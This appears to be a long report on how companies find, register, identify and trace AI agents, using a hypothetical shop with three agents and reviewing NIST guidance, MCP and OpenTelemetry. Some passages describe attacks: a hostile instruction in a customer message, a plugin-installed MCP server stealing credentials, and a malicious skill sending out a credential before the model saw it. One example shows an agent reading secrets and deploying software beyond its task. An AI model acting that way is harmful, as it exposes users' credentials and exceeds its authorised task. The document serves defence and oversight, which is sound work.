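Magertron argues that most of the evidence already exists and the hard part is combining it. A large company has device management records, proxy logs, login logs, package lists, code repositories and the settings files on every laptop. Magertron recommends software, which it calls an "MCP governance plane", that collects these records, removes duplicates and flags anything without an owner. The essay is about finding MCP servers, not agents in general, and Magertron considers agents' settings files the most valuable source for this. It also acknowledges that a thorough search requires software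 on the endpoints.

Part of this dispute is about control rather than discovery. A company can stop an agent at either the endpoint or the gateway, but even if one is better for stopping agents, it doesn't necessarily find more of them. For discovery, the case for combining records is strongest, because no single method is likely to find all of A, B and C. The vendors' products also support this. Okta gets its data on laptop agents from CrowdStrike, and Microsoft sells the endpoint, network and identity methods together. SUNY, a customer, uses both Cloudflare's network records and CrowdStrike's endpoint records.

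Combining results from several tools requires someone to match the records. Defender might report Claude Code on a laptop, the proxy might log a connection from an employee, and the code scan might find a settings file in the payment project. These could be three agents or one. If the software cannot determine which, the combined list will be longer than any of its sources but no more accurate.

### Estimating how many agents remain unfound

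Two overlapping searches can also give a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

If an endpoint scan finds 400 agents and a network scan finds 300, with 200 on both lists, the company knows of 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 agents.

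| | Network scan found it | Network scan missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint scan found it | 200 | 200 |
| Endpoint scan missed it | 100 | Unknown |

The network scan found half of the 400 agents on the endpoint list. If it finds half of all agents, its 300 are half of the total, so the total is 600. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

400 × 300 / 200 = 600

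About 100 agents would then still be undiscovered. Chance alone should shift this estimate by no more than about 35 either way, so it looks quite precise.

The estimate's accuracy depends far more on the assumptions than on chance. The formula requires the scans to be independent, meaning that the network scan is equally likely to find an agent whether or not the endpoint scan found it. Agents that neither scan can reach violate this assumption. If the company also has 300 agents like C on outside platforms, the true total is 900, but both scans return the same lists as before and the estimate is still 600. The formula estimates only the number of agents that both scans have some chance of finding.

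The estimate can also be too low when every agent is within reach. Endpoint products recognise popular agents more easily than obscure ones, and so do the catalogues that network searches use. Suppose the company has 400 popular coding agents and 600 less common ones:

| | Popular agents | Less common agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by the endpoint scan | 320 (80%) | 80 (13%) | 400 |
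| Found by the network scan | 240 (60%) | 60 (10%) | 300 |
| Found by both | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The totals in the last three rows are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 600. But the company has 1,000 agents and has missed 500 of them instead of 100. The estimate is too low because both scans are good at finding the same popular products, which makes the overlap large even though the scans miss half of the agents. A team could reduce the error by making a separate estimate for each kind of agent, if it has enough of each.

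Some product combinations are even less independent. Okta gets its data on laptop agents from CrowdStrike, so a company that compared the two lists would find almost complete overlap because it would be comparing CrowdStrike's data with itself. If the same 400 agents were on both lists, the formula would give a total of 400, which would suggest that none were missing.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the team fails to recognise 50 of the 200 matches, the overlap falls to 150 and the estimate rises to 800. If 60 of the agents that only the network scan found are really scripts like the nightly one, removing them lowers the estimate to 480. The two scans also have to count the same thing, and they probably don't if one lists each combination of user, device and agent type and the other lists connections. A team that has dealt with all these problems can reasonably treat 600 as a minimum,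 but not as the total.

### How often the products find what they look for

A measured detection rate would be more useful than a list of supported products. The Microsoft, Okta and GitGuardian documentation describes what each product covers but doesn't give the share of agents it finds. Scalzi's outside account of Defender explains the product's sources and settings but does not test them. The figure "more than 60 agents" therefore refers to the kinds of agent Defender should recognise, and does not measure the share of copies it finds on a company's laptops.

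A company can measure this by setting up test agents and checking which ones appear. The shop might put 20 on its laptops, with some in containers, some installed as editor extensions and a few written by its own engineers. Suppose the endpoint scan finds 12 of them, or 60%. If it finds real agents at the same rate, the 400 on its list imply a total of about 670. With only 20 test agents the uncertainty is large, and the result is consistent with anything from about 510 to 1,030. The test agents also have to resemble the real ones, and the team has to guess at the mix because it does not know what it has failed to find. A clear advantage over comparing two scans is that the team can examine the eight agents the product missed and find out why.

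## Registering agents and giving them identities

A company can also require owners to declare their agents in a list, called a registry, and set its systems to refuse any agent that isn't on it. If the online shop's ticket system did this, agent C would fail the next Friday, the manager would get no summary, and the employee in finance would probably call the IT department to complain. The security team would then know about C without having searched for it.

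This works only if the ticket system can detect that a request comes from an agent and identify which one, and currently it often can't.

### Agents that use a person's login

The code repository records agent A's fix under the engineer's name because the token that comes with the request is the engineer's.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company logins, and calls sharing credentials a bad idea in all contexts. The main problem is accountability. Suppose the repository's log shows that the engineer deleted a colleague's work at 14:20, and the engineer blames A. The log can't show which of them did it, though A's transcript might if it still exists. An engineer who really had deleted the work could give the same excuse. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, which means having evidence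 that prevents people from credibly denying what they did.

Amazon's CJ Moses told the CrowdStrike conference that identity had covered two categories for decades, humans and computers, and now needs a third, as Columbus reports. What the repository can record depends on how A gets its access:

| How A gets access | What the repository can record |
|---|---|
| A uses the engineer's login | The engineer changed the file |
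| A's token names both A and the engineer | A changed the file for the engineer |
| A has an account of its own | A changed the file |

The arrangement in the middle row is called delegation. NIST recommends a similar arrangement, in which each agent has its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. With a separate account, the shop needs another record, such as a registry, to connect A to the engineer.

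### What an identifier should identify

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier as an attribute *i* that has a value *i*(*x*) for every agent *x* in a given domain, with *i*(*x*₁) ≠ *i*(*x*₂) for any two different agents. Model names and version numbers can fail this test because agents from the same release can share them. Ten engineers' copies of one coding agent, for example, might all have the same values. The paper calls such attributes partial identifiers. They would still help a team find every copy of a faulty version. The paper favors full identifiers that software generates from cryptographic keys, because these are unique without a central office to issue them.

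Proposals also differ in what they identify. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The ID would also lead to information about other instances of the same kind, much as identifying one Boeing 747 leads to information about the rest. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a unique identifier that links an action to an agent and to the agent's user, developers and deployer. An "agent card" attached to the identifier holds further details.

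A session is too small a unit for approval, so the shop could register agent B once and give each session an ID that points to B's entry.

An identifier may also work only within one domain. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls such identifiers local and distinguishes them from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The name of B's service account is local, so the delivery company can't use it to identify B when B asks the company's agent about a missing parcel. Standards groups are still working on such problems. Flanagan, an identity specialist, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan adds that much of the discussion was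 not particularly new.

### Registration step by step

Agent B is the easiest of the three to register. The manager of B's team first declares it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* recommends an entry that names the agent's purpose, its owner, the tools it may use and its risk tier. A person decides whether to accept the entry.

B then needs its own keys or certificates, which would make it what the six cyber agencies (ASD's ACSC and its partners) call "a distinct principal". Pasting a permanent key into B's settings would be quickest, but anyone who copied the key could use it. A safer way is SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to running programs. As Infosys explains, the program gives an attestation service evidence about itself, including its code image, the platform it runs on and what launched it. If the service verifies the evidence, it issues an identity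 document that soon expires. The cluster can do this whenever it starts a copy of B, and B's code contains no long-lived secret for an attacker to steal.

When B asks for a customer's payments, the payment system checks the document and what B's registry entry permits. The agencies recommend refusing any agent or key that is missing from the registry. They also want systems to check every request, because a program that checks permission only at start-up can keep acting on permission that has since been withdrawn. If the shop removed B from the registry, a check on each request would stop B's next query, but a start-up check might let B continue for days.

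The last step is to compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, which the agencies say organisations should do periodically. Suppose the shop has 40 registered agents and its searches find 46, with 35 on both lists. The five registered agents that the searches didn't find may be retired, in which case somebody should cancel their credentials. The 11 unregistered agents must be using someone else's credentials or systems that don't check the registry. The comparison won't reveal unregistered agents that the searches cannot reach, so a company with a registry still needs discovery.

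The agencies put this advice in a section mainly for developers, and suggest that operators may want to consult it when choosing agents. That emphasis seems wrong, because although A's developer can give A a way to hold its own keys, only the shop can keep a registry that covers A, B and C.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires its agencies to give each agent a unique identity, with its own role and access privileges. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said the US government did not yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

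In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how existing standards could distinguish agents from people, connect agents to the users they act for and log actions under the agent's identity. The center is considering SPIFFE, OAuth, the standard behind C's access to the tickets, and SCIM, which automates creating and cancelling accounts across systems.

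Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware. They also ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The initial project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's shopping agent that writes to B.

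The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has released a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and says a draft project description will follow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session, still listed the project as "planned". In October, NIST added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) to its series of blog posts. Companies now have official advice to keep a registry, but not yet the NCCoE's worked example of how to do it.

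### Registration by a sensor

CrowdStrike has automated the first two steps. When Falcon Guardian registered an engineer's Claude agent in the September demonstration, it discovered the agent and gave it credentials "in the same motion", as Columbus puts it.

Registering every agent as soon as it is found is convenient and keeps the list up to date even when people forget to fill in forms. But nobody has approved the agents added this way. A registry is useful partly because an entry means that somebody has decided the agent may operate and has agreed to answer for it. If the customer with 18,000 agents and 300 approvals used this method, its registry would have 18,000 entries, and the gap that alarmed its security team would disappear from the records without anyone having reviewed another agent. Infosys avoids this by leaving the decision to a person.

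A company can keep the convenience of automatic registration if registering an agent doesn't also give it access. The sensor could create an entry marked "pending", with the device's user as the provisional owner and a credential that grants no access until someone approves it. A company with thousands of entries to review would have to approve standard setups in bulk and examine the exceptions.

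Giving an agent its own identity also doesn't remove its old credentials. If the engineer's agent can still use the engineer's login, the repository may keep recording the engineer's name. The registry doesn't affect what the agent can reach until the shop takes away the borrowed login, or at least stops the agent from using it.

### Five agents tested against a registry

Agent A can have its own account on the code repository, with permission only to propose changes to the payment project. But it is hard to ensure that A uses that account. NIST says that running agents locally with the user's account lets them impersonate the user, and makes it hard to keep a central list of agents' identities. If another engineer installs a copy of A and gives it their own login, the repository cannot block that copy without also blocking the engineer.

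The shop could require engineers to touch a physical security key before each change to the code. An agent cannot touch the key, but engineers may start touching it out of habit, similar to the "consent fatigue" NIST describes for approval requests.

**Agent B** fits the registry well because the shop controls its code, its servers and the payment system. But B shares its service account with the service's ordinary code, so the developers would have to give B's tools their own credential to distinguish the model's requests from the rest.

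Registration also doesn't stop B from obeying a hostile instruction in a customer's message. SpruceID, a digital identity company, argues that limits on what an agent can do still contain the damage when such an attack succeeds. So the list of permitted tools in B's entry may matter more than the proof of its identity.

**Agent C** has no identity of its own that the shop can check, because the ticket system grants access to the platform as a whole. An administrator can usually require approval before any new platform connects to the tickets. This would have alerted the security team to the platform on the afternoon the employee built C, but it would not stop the employee from building more agents once the platform was approved. Only the vendor can fix that, by giving each agent its own identity that the ticket system can check.

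**Short-lived sub-agents** are too numerous for anyone to approve individually. The ten engineers' agents start 300 a day, and approving them at two minutes each would take ten hours, so the parent agent's entry has to cover them. In their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and say that agents should not pass on authority without an expiry time and a recorded "grant chain". For example, A could start a sub-agent to write tests and give it a token that names the engineer, A and the sub-agent, allows changes only to the test folder and expires after 20 minutes. If A's harness passes on A's own token instead, the repository records the sub-agent's work as A's.

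NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry this kind of information along a chain of people and agents, with less authority at each step. Every harness and service along the chain would have to support it.

**An agent that borrows a person's session** is the hardest case. Suppose an employee signs in to the shop's accounting system and then lets an agent operate the browser. The browser attaches the same proof of login, called a token, to the agent's clicks as to the employee's. Some newer protections tie the token to a secret key on one device so that a thief can't use it elsewhere, but they don't help here because the agent is using the right browser on the right device. The accounting system might notice unusually fast clicking, but it would only be guessing from behaviour who is at work.

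### Where a registry can refuse an agent

A service can demand registration most easily if only agents use it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that parties who expect to deal only with agents could require an ID before any interaction, while those who also deal with other systems may find this harder. Ordinary software doesn't have such IDs, and extending the scheme to all programs could be infeasible. For the online shop, the difference looks like this:

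| Service | Who or what uses it | Can it refuse unregistered agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal MCP server for payment records | Agents only | Yes |
| Model gateway | Agents and other programs that call a model | Yes, if the other programs register too |
| Code repository | Agents and engineers | Only those that don't use an engineer's login |
| Ticket system | Staff, agents and connected platforms | It can refuse a platform, but not one agent on it |
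| Another company's website | Anyone | The shop has no control over it |

In the first two rows, the shop can enforce the rule as long as agents have no other way to reach the payment records or a model. If engineers can still query the payment database directly, an unregistered copy of A can do the same with an engineer's password. In the other rows, the registry is mostly a list of agents whose owners chose to comply.

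Even a strict check can admit the wrong program. In another CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, Claude Code installed a plugin that set up an MCP server on the laptop, and the server stole credentials on every tool call. CrowdStrike said its sensor caught the theft. If the stolen credentials had included a registered agent's key, a service that checked only the key would have accepted any program that presented it. The agencies therefore recommend requiring fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request, and proof that the agent is running its expected, unmodified code. That is practical for B on the cluster, but much less so for a coding agent that engineers extend with plugins.

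Identifiers also create risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. Flanagan asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. If A's identifier names the engineer and A presents it to every website it reads, those sites can learn what the engineer is researching. The shop could avoid this by showing the engineer's name only to its own systems and giving outsiders an identifier that only the shop can trace to the engineer.

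Registration also has to be worth the engineer's effort. An engineer who registers A has to fill in a form and gets an agent with less access, while a colleague who doesn't register keeps an agent with all of their own access. NIST writes of consumer services that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", and the same seems true inside a company. The shop could, for instance, approve standard setups of A within minutes and give registered agents access to test data that engineers otherwise have to request by hand.

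## How a trace of an agent's work is recorded

Agent B's registry entry lists its owner and permitted tools, but doesn't record what B did for the customer who paid twice. The ticket system and the code repository each hold part of that history, and only a ticket number connects them. Tracing joins such records automatically. Engineers used it before language models existed, mostly to find out why a request that passed through a dozen servers was slow or failed.

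### Spans, parents and trees

A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a database query. It has a name, a start time, an end time and any details the program adds. It also has its own ID, the ID of its parent (the operation that caused it) and a trace ID, which every span in the same task shares. The first span has no parent and is called the root. A trace store, the database that collects the spans, builds a tree by starting from the root and attaching each span to its parent.

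Each program sends its spans to the trace store, which later assembles them into a tree. Programs pass one another only the trace ID and the ID of the current span, which is called context propagation. A program uses these IDs to attach its own span in the right place, and without them it cannot detect that it is part of a larger task.

### The traceparent header

On the web, programs pass the two IDs in a header, a line of information that accompanies a request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that sets web standards, names the header "traceparent" and fixes its format. A typical value is 55 characters long:

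`00-7c1e9a40d2b85f36e07a4c91b3d6280f-5be2714f09ac36d8-01`

| Field | Characters | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 | 00 | The version of the format |
| trace-id | 32 | 7c1e…280f | The task |
| parent-id | 16 | 5be2…36d8 | The caller's current span |
| trace-flags | 2 | 01 | The caller may have recorded its span |

Hyphens separate the fields, which contain only digits and the letters a to f. A program that receives the header sends the same trace-id in its own requests but replaces the parent-id with the ID of its own span. If no header arrives, a program that does tracing starts a new trace with a new trace-id.

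The last field exists because recording every trace is expensive. Many companies keep only a sample, and W3C gives one in 100 as an example. That rate is enough to find a slow page, but it leaves only a 1% chance of having the trace of a particular double charge. A team that wants traces for investigations therefore has to keep them for all of its agents' tasks.

A service also can't verify from the header who sent it. An attacker can forge one, and W3C warns that forged trace-ids could make monitoring data unusable. W3C therefore lets a service start a new trace where requests cross a trust boundary. The shop should do this for any request from a customer's browser, and the delivery company may well do it for requests from B.

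### The double charge as one trace

In the original story, the engineer read B's ticket and passed the task to A. For both agents' work to form one trace, the identifier must also pass from B to A. Suppose the ticket system saves the identifier with the ticket, and the engineer starts A with a small script that reads it from the ticket. Below, short numbers replace the 16-character IDs, and all 20 spans share one trace ID.

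| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | B's service | invoke_agent: handle the complaint |
| 2 | 1 | B's service | chat: the model asks for the payments |
| 3 | 1 | B's service | execute_tool: look up payments |
| 4 | 3 | Payment MCP server | Run the query, find two charges |
| 5 | 1 | B's service | chat: the model asks for a ticket |
| 6 | 1 | B's service | execute_tool: file a ticket |
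| 7 | 6 | Ticket system | Save the ticket |
| 8 | 1 | B's service | chat: the model writes the reply |
| 9 | 7 | Engineer's script | Read the ticket, start A |
| 10 | 9 | A's harness | invoke_agent: work on the ticket |
| 11 | 10 | A's harness | chat: the model asks for the payment code |
| 12 | 10 | A's harness | execute_tool: read the file |
| 13 | 10 | A's harness | chat: the model writes a fix |
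| 14 | 10 | A's harness | execute_tool: edit the file |
| 15 | 10 | A's harness | chat: the model asks for a test run |
| 16 | 10 | A's harness | execute_tool: run the tests |
| 17 | 16 | Test program | Run the tests |
| 18 | 10 | A's harness | chat: the model asks to submit the change |
| 19 | 10 | A's harness | execute_tool: submit the change |
| 20 | 19 | Code repository | Save the proposed change |

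If the change in span 20 looks suspicious, an investigator can use the trace to follow a path that no single log in the company shows. It runs back through parent spans 19, 10, 9, 7 and 6 to span 1, where a stranger's message entered the system.

If the ticket system discards the identifier, the script creates a new trace ID and span 9 becomes a root. Spans 1 to 8 then form one trace and spans 9 to 20 another, and neither contains an error. The first looks like a finished support case, and the second looks like an engineer repairing the payment code on their own initiative. tianpan.co's *The traceparent header your gateway dropped between LLM call and tool execution* describes the same symptom, in which the agent's trace looks clean but the database write the user wanted is recorded in another trace.

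If A is Claude Code and the engineer types the task in, the two traces stay separate by design. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions ignore an incoming identifier to avoid picking up a stray one from a build pipeline or container. Only runs started by another program accept it, which is why the example needs a script.

Separate traces joined by links are sometimes better than a single tree, for example when a ticket waits three days and several agents work on it. A link is a note in one span that points to a span in another trace. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, recommends a separate linked trace for each sub-agent, whereas Claude Code places a sub-agent's spans under the parent agent's tool call. An investigator can follow either arrangement if somebody recorded the connection.

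### Who has to add the recording code

Instrumenting a program means adding code that records its spans and passes the identifier on. The 20 spans come from seven programs, and no single team at the shop controls all seven.

The shop bought A as a finished product, so its traces depend on what the vendor built into the harness. Claude Code can record each model call and tool call, but tracing is a beta feature and is off by default. Unless configured otherwise, the spans omit the user's prompt and the details of tool calls, so they show that A ran a command but not which one. Including these details may put passwords and customers' data in the trace store, and AAIF advises redacting such data before it leaves the machine, where possible. A project's settings file can also turn off the export, unless an administrator has fixed that setting centrally or the engineer's environment sets it.

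Spans can go missing even when tracing is on. If Claude Code can't reach the trace store, it keeps working and by default drops the spans without showing an error, according to Anthropic's developer guide. It sends spans every five seconds and loses any unsent ones if somebody kills the process, so a responder who kills a misbehaving agent could lose the record of its last few seconds.

The harness also has to pass the identifier on. Claude Code gives it to each command it runs through an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits from whatever started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes formats and code for traces and other measurements, standardises this method in *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, which has "stable" status. The method helps only if the command reads the variable, and many ordinary command-line programs don't.

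When a company routes its model calls through its own gateway, Claude Code by default stops passing the identifier in headers, because some proxies reject headers they do not recognise. It also stops passing it through the environment variable. A company that installed a gateway to record its agents better would therefore lose part of their traces until it changed a setting.

Gateways can also fail to pass the header on. The tianpan.co post reports that LiteLLM removes it by default and that another gateway, Bifrost, reads it but leaves it out of the request to the model provider. These are one blogger's observations, and the post wrongly calls OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI "finalized", so a team should test its own gateway before relying on these reports. The post is more convincing about message queues, where one program leaves a job for another to collect later. Both programs need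 code to pass the identifier along, and a developer can easily forget to add it to one of them.

For B, the shop's developers choose the library and can add spans themselves. The agent library Strands Agents inserts the identifier into calls to MCP servers, but its code for receiving the identifier works only for servers in the same process, so a payment server running elsewhere needs its own instrumentation. Version 2 of the standard Python package for MCP passes the identifier without extra instrumentation. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) describes the change that added this tracing code, which records nothing until the developer sets up OpenTelemetry.

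Some add-ons, such as a package from the monitoring company Arize, carry the identifier between an agent and an MCP server but don't create spans. To record spans, developers have to install a second package in both programs and send the spans to the same project. If the payment team and the support team use different trace stores, related spans will be split between the two stores.

The ticket system in the example probably belongs to an outside vendor. The shop can record span 6, its own request to file a ticket, but only the vendor can record span 7. B's developers could work around this by writing the identifier into a custom field on the ticket. Span 9 would then have span 6 as its parent.

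### OpenTelemetry's names and the MCP specification

The names "invoke_agent", "chat" and "execute_tool" in the table come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. Shared names let a team search for every tool call at once, whichever library made it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines fields for the agent's name and ID, the conversation, the model and the amount of text it processed. The trace includes the agent's instructions and the messages only if developers turn on those options.

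These conventions are still in "Development", so the names they define can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field for the provider's name, so a saved search that used the old field would return nothing. The project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August.

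The trace ID and parent ID join spans regardless of their names, so the unsettled names do not break traces, but they do make spans harder to search for. Claude Code, for instance, names its tool spans "claude_code.tool", so a search for "execute_tool" would miss all of A's tool calls, even though they would still appear in the tree.

Developers using MCP could have put the identifier in differently named fields. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), in the version of the specification dated 28 July 2026, reserves the names "traceparent", "tracestate" and "baggage" inside "_meta", the part of a request that holds information about the request itself. "traceparent" holds the W3C value, and "tracestate" holds extra data for particular tracing products. In its proposal for the change, the Model Context Protocol project warned that a variant such as "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent"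 would break traces.

The identifier goes inside the request because many MCP servers are small programs on the same machine as the agent. They communicate through the machine's input and output channels, which have no web headers. OpenObserve points out that the "_meta" field works for both local and remote servers.

The specification makes trace context, including the identifier, optional and requires the W3C format only "when present". By contrast, a client must include the protocol version and its own capabilities in every request, and a server must reject a request without them. A harness that never sends trace context and a server that ignores it can both comply, so a product's claim to support the July 2026 specification is weak evidence that it will produce connected traces.

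The same version also makes the identifier more important because it defines MCP as stateless. A server must treat each request separately and must not assume that requests on one connection belong to one conversation. An investigator who groups the payment server's log by connection could therefore mix two customers' cases together.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends "traceparent" to remote MCP servers as an HTTP header, so a server that checks only "_meta" may not find it.

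"Baggage" carries extra labels along with the identifier. Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, proposes using it to carry the ID of the user who delegated authority to an agent. The code repository could then log the engineer's name beside A's. Any program along the way could change the label, so it doesn't prove who delegated the authority. AAIF also cautions that baggage travels further than people expect and should contain nothing sensitive, so a random user number would be safer than an email address.

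### How often a long chain breaks

The identifier changes hands six times in the example. It goes from B to the payment server and to the ticket system, from the ticket to the script, from the script to A, and from A to the test program and the code repository. Suppose each handover keeps it 95% of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that all six keep it is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so about 74% of tasks produce an unbroken trace and about one in four comes apart somewhere. With 20 handovers, only 36% would stay whole. To get 95% of six-handover tasks into one piece, each handover would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

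The 95% figure is invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. If all six handovers failed on the same tasks, 95% of traces would be unbroken. If no two handovers failed on the same task, 30% of traces would break, leaving 70% unbroken. The share of unbroken traces must be between 70% and 95%, so 74% is close to the worst case for handovers this reliable.

Many handovers either always work or always fail. For example, a ticket system with nowhere to store the identifier loses it on every task, so no trace from complaint to code change is complete, even if the other five handovers work. Finding the handover that fails therefore helps the team more than estimating an average success rate.

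A simple way to look for breaks is to count the root spans, which are spans without a parent, in each session. tianpan.co suggests counting them over five-minute windows and says there should be one for each message a user sends the agent. If a customer sends B one message and the store shows four root spans for that session, the identifier was probably lost three times.

This check works only for spans that carry the session's ID. Claude Code adds one to its own spans by default, but the payment server won't have B's session ID unless B passes it on, perhaps as baggage. The check also misses the break between B and A, because they run in different sessions. Each session would have exactly one root, so both would pass.

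To cover these cases, the team can list the programs that should never start a task. The payment MCP server acts only when an agent calls it, so any root span from that server suggests a lost identifier. The same is true of the engineer's script, which should always get its parent ID from the ticket. The team should also count spans whose parent ID matches no span in the store. These suggest that the identifier was passed on but the parent's span never reached the store, perhaps because somebody killed the parent process before it sent its records.

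A program with no instrumentation produces no spans, so it adds nothing to these counts. A perfect score could mean that every handover works or that half the programs record nothing. Sending a test complaint through the system and checking for all 20 expected spans would distinguish the two.

### Recording from outside the agent

The other way to record an agent's work is to monitor the machine it runs on. A program must send a request, known as a system call, to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Security software can record each call, the process that made it and the time. EDR software on laptops already records many of these events. On the network, a recorder can log each connection's destination and the amount of data sent.

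This method requires no cooperation from the agent or its vendor. It works for a harness that an engineer has just written, even if tracing is off, though an agent with administrator rights might disable the recorder. It also covers activity that the harness cannot detect. During CrowdStrike's demonstration of a credential-stealing MCP server, the harness's spans might have shown only successful tool calls, whereas a network record could have shown the server contacting an address it did not need for its work.

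Recording an agent from the outside doesn't capture why it acted, because system calls do not contain the reason. *Introducing Beacon*, a post by justindsouza, describes an invented coding agent that is asked to update one unit test, a small check on a piece of code. The laptop's log shows a change to the test file, then a read of a file of secrets, a change to the settings of the live system and a command that deploys software. Each of these actions could be normal during some other task. The log does not contain the engineer's request, so a reader can't tell that the last three had nothing to do with it. The post promotes a product, but the example is fair, and anyone could reproduce it with ordinary EDR records.

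When A runs a command, the operating system records that A's harness started the process. B's actions are harder to trace. Its service might be handling 40 conversations in one process when two model replies arrive in the same second and two payment queries leave over the same database connection. From outside the process, either reply could have caused either query, so a recorder has to match them by timing or by finding the same order number in a reply and a query. Matching by timing becomes less reliable as the service gets busier.

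Matching by content requires the text, but connections to model providers are normally encrypted, so a recorder on the network can capture only the destination, timing and size of the traffic. A recorder on the agent's machine can sometimes copy the text before the program encrypts it, as the research system AgentSight does, but the recorder then also holds every prompt and customer message that passes through.

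Spans recorded inside the harness avoid most of this guesswork, because the harness can link each tool call to the model output that contained it. They still don't show which part of the context led the model to make the call. If A's context contains the engineer's request and a customer's complaint quoted in the ticket, the trace shows that both were there before the edit to the payment code. An investigator has to read the text and judge which one the model was following.

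The two kinds of record can be combined if they share details that can be matched, such as process numbers and accurate timestamps. Asymptote's Beacon, the product in justindsouza's post, collects OpenTelemetry data from agents that export it, along with other signals from the laptop, and puts them in one format. Once the records were combined, a command in the system-call record with no matching tool span would deserve attention, because either the harness failed to record it or something else on the machine ran it. The shop cannot do any of this for agent C, whose harness runs on the platform vendor's servers, so it has to ask the vendor for C's traces.

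## How vendors' "end-to-end tracing" claims hold up

Several vendors say that they trace agents "end to end", and whether they do depends on which two ends they mean. Engineers usually mean that they can follow one request through all the programs that handle it. A security team might expect more, because it has to find out everything an agent did and what happened as a result. At the online shop, the phrase could refer to at least four different records:

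| From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | The answer, inside one instrumented application | A customer's complaint, B's model calls and tool calls, and B's reply |
| A prompt | Its effects on one device | The engineer's request to A, and the files, processes and network connections it led to on the laptop |
| An identity | The resources it touched across services | Everything that B's service account read or changed in the payment records and the ticket system |
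| A person's instruction | Every later effect, anywhere | The complaint, B's ticket, A's fix, and every payment that the new code handles from then on |

What "end-to-end tracing" requires depends on which ends the vendor means. An application can record the path from prompt to answer by itself. Tracing a prompt to its effects on a device usually requires a recorder outside the application, because a command that an agent runs can start other programs that the application doesn't record. Tracing an identity requires logs from every service that distinguish the agent from the person whose login it uses. Tracing an instruction to every later effect would require all of these records, plus the cooperation of every outside company involved. No product can trace an agent that the company's searches have missed.

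### What the products advertise and document

The contrast between advertising and documentation is clearest for Weave, a tracing tool for developers from Weights & Biases. A translated copy of the company's promotional article *Evaluating your MCP and A2A agents with W&B Weave* says Weave will "automatically capture end-to-end traces from agents built using MCP". Weave's documentation, however, says the tool records the agent's side and the MCP server's side separately and "doesn't provide end-to-end visibility into their interaction".

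If the shop used Weave, it could see B ask for a customer's payments and the payment server run a query, but it couldn't see that the request caused the query. If several customers wrote in at once, an investigator would have to match requests to queries by time or content. The developers also have to add Weave to both programs, which they can't do for an outside vendor's server. Alex Volkov, who works on Weave, described this loss of visibility in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*. Weave's documentation refers to a proposal to add trace support to MCP. MCP's July 2026 specification has since reserved fields for it, so Weave may be able to link the request to the query.

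Langfuse, a similar tool, already lets developers connect the two sides. Its *MCP Tracing* advertises "end-to-end tracing of MCP clients and servers" and then explains that the two produce separate traces by default. Developers can join them by writing code that passes the trace identifier in each request. So the claim can be true of B and the payment server, but only after the shop's developers have added that code.

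*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) checked the documentation of five tracing products in September, including Weave and Langfuse, and found no built-in way in any of them to record processes, files and network connections independently of the application. The paper acknowledges that customers could add such records themselves, but by default these products show what the application reports about itself.

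Datadog is fairly open about its limits. Its AI Guard product checks prompts, responses and tool calls in agents that developers have instrumented. Levine and colleagues advise customers to preserve the whole path from the first request to its later effects, but add that customers also need identity logs and cloud audit logs once an action leaves the application. Someone then has to connect three names: the person or service that started the work, the agent that asked for the action, and the account that the receiving service checked. Datadog can help a team follow an identity across services, but the team needs other records besides AI Guard's trace.

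Levine and colleagues also describe an attack that a record from prompt to answer can miss. Datadog's researchers tested a malicious skill for Claude Code that ran commands while the harness was preparing the skill's text for the model. The commands sent a credential to an outsider before the model received anything. The model then refused to use the skill. An investigator who had only the model's inputs and outputs might conclude that the defences had worked.

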